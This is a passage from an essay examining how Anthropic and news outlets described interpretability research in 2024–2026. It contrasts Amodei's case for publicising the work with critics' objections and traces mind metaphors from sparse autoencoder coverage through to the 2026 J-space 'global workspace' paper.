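In his 2025 essay, Amodei gives the fullest argument for publicising this research, though he isn't answering these critics. He thinks AI is improving so quickly that interpretability may not be ready in time. He bets that it will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and he sets Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He writes that the field gets less attention than the constant release of new models, so he asks rival companies to give it more resources and asks scientists to join it.

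He said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require them. He added that competitors who didn't like this should invest in the field too. He also conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value", which is close to what Casper had said a year earlier.

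If Amodei is right about the race, Anthropic had a good reason to publicize its research, and a vivid title probably helped. A commenter on Casper's post argued that eye-catching results build excitement for the field. Neither argument explains why Anthropic's post didn't include a sentence about the imperfect copy. Excitement can also attract people to the wrong method, and DeepMind's team came to think that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders.

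Hendrycks and Hiscott used Amodei's own MRI comparison to argue against him. They pointed out that an MRI scan shows blood flow and the areas of the brain associated with certain tasks, but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They would welcome an "MRI for AI" that was limited in the same way.

### The metaphors in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Anthropic had moved on to tracing how features affect one another, and some of the headlines grew bolder. VentureBeat (2025) ran one saying that the company's scientists had exposed how AI actually thinks. In the article, Joshua Batson of Anthropic says that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers". The headline was somewhat better supported than the mind metaphors of 2024, because the new research examined the steps leading to an answer.

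A report by the news agency AFP, published by ABS-CBN (2025), used the phrase "delving into digital minds" without putting "minds" in quotation marks. But it also quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called understanding an entire language model "an incredibly ambitious task" and compared it to fully understanding the human brain, which neuroscientists haven't done. Most of the 2024 reports included no comment from outside Anthropic.

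In February 2026 the New Yorker published *What Is Claude?*, a long article about Anthropic by Gideon Lewis-Kraus. He describes interpretability researchers as "new cartographers" who are mapping what language models are, but he is more careful than most of the reporters of 2024. He starts by calling a language model a "monumental pile of small numbers", and he says the mapping has only begun. He also cites Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, who says people don't have to choose between believing in machine intelligence and mocking it, because it is all right "to not know".

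The magazine was less careful in its subheading, which described researchers trying to understand the system's "mind" and "putting it on the therapy couch". One reader objected in the comments that such language helps the sales pitch and that these are computers, not people. Describing AI in human terms is hard to avoid. In a passage that Longreads (2026) reprinted from the article, Anthropic's Amanda Askell calls Claude "neither a robot nor a human", then asks readers to imagine how hard it must be for the models to understand this about themselves.

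Anthropic used its most explicitly mental language in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word the model is ready to say, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They called these patterns the J-space and compared them with the thoughts a person can put into words. Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that when one of these patterns is active, the model has the linked word "on its mind".

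The researchers had better grounds for this than Anthropic had for its 2024 title. They found each pattern by calculating what makes the model more likely to say a particular word later, so they didn't have to guess its label from examples. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. They also defined "access consciousness" to mean only that information is available for report and reasoning, and they took "no position" on whether the model has experiences. Mowshowitz, who had worried in 2024 about people making too much of the Sonnet study, wrote in *No Space Like J-Space* (2026) that this work felt like "a major advance".

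News outlets differed in how cautiously they reported the new claims. The Indian Express (2026) put "thinking" in quotation marks, mentioned earlier scepticism about Anthropic's claims, and reported the company's denial that it had proved Claude conscious. The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, put "mind" in quotation marks in its headline, but its article described what happens when Claude "thinks". The Decoder, which in 2024 had pictured Anthropic shining a candle into the black box, ran the headline *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026).
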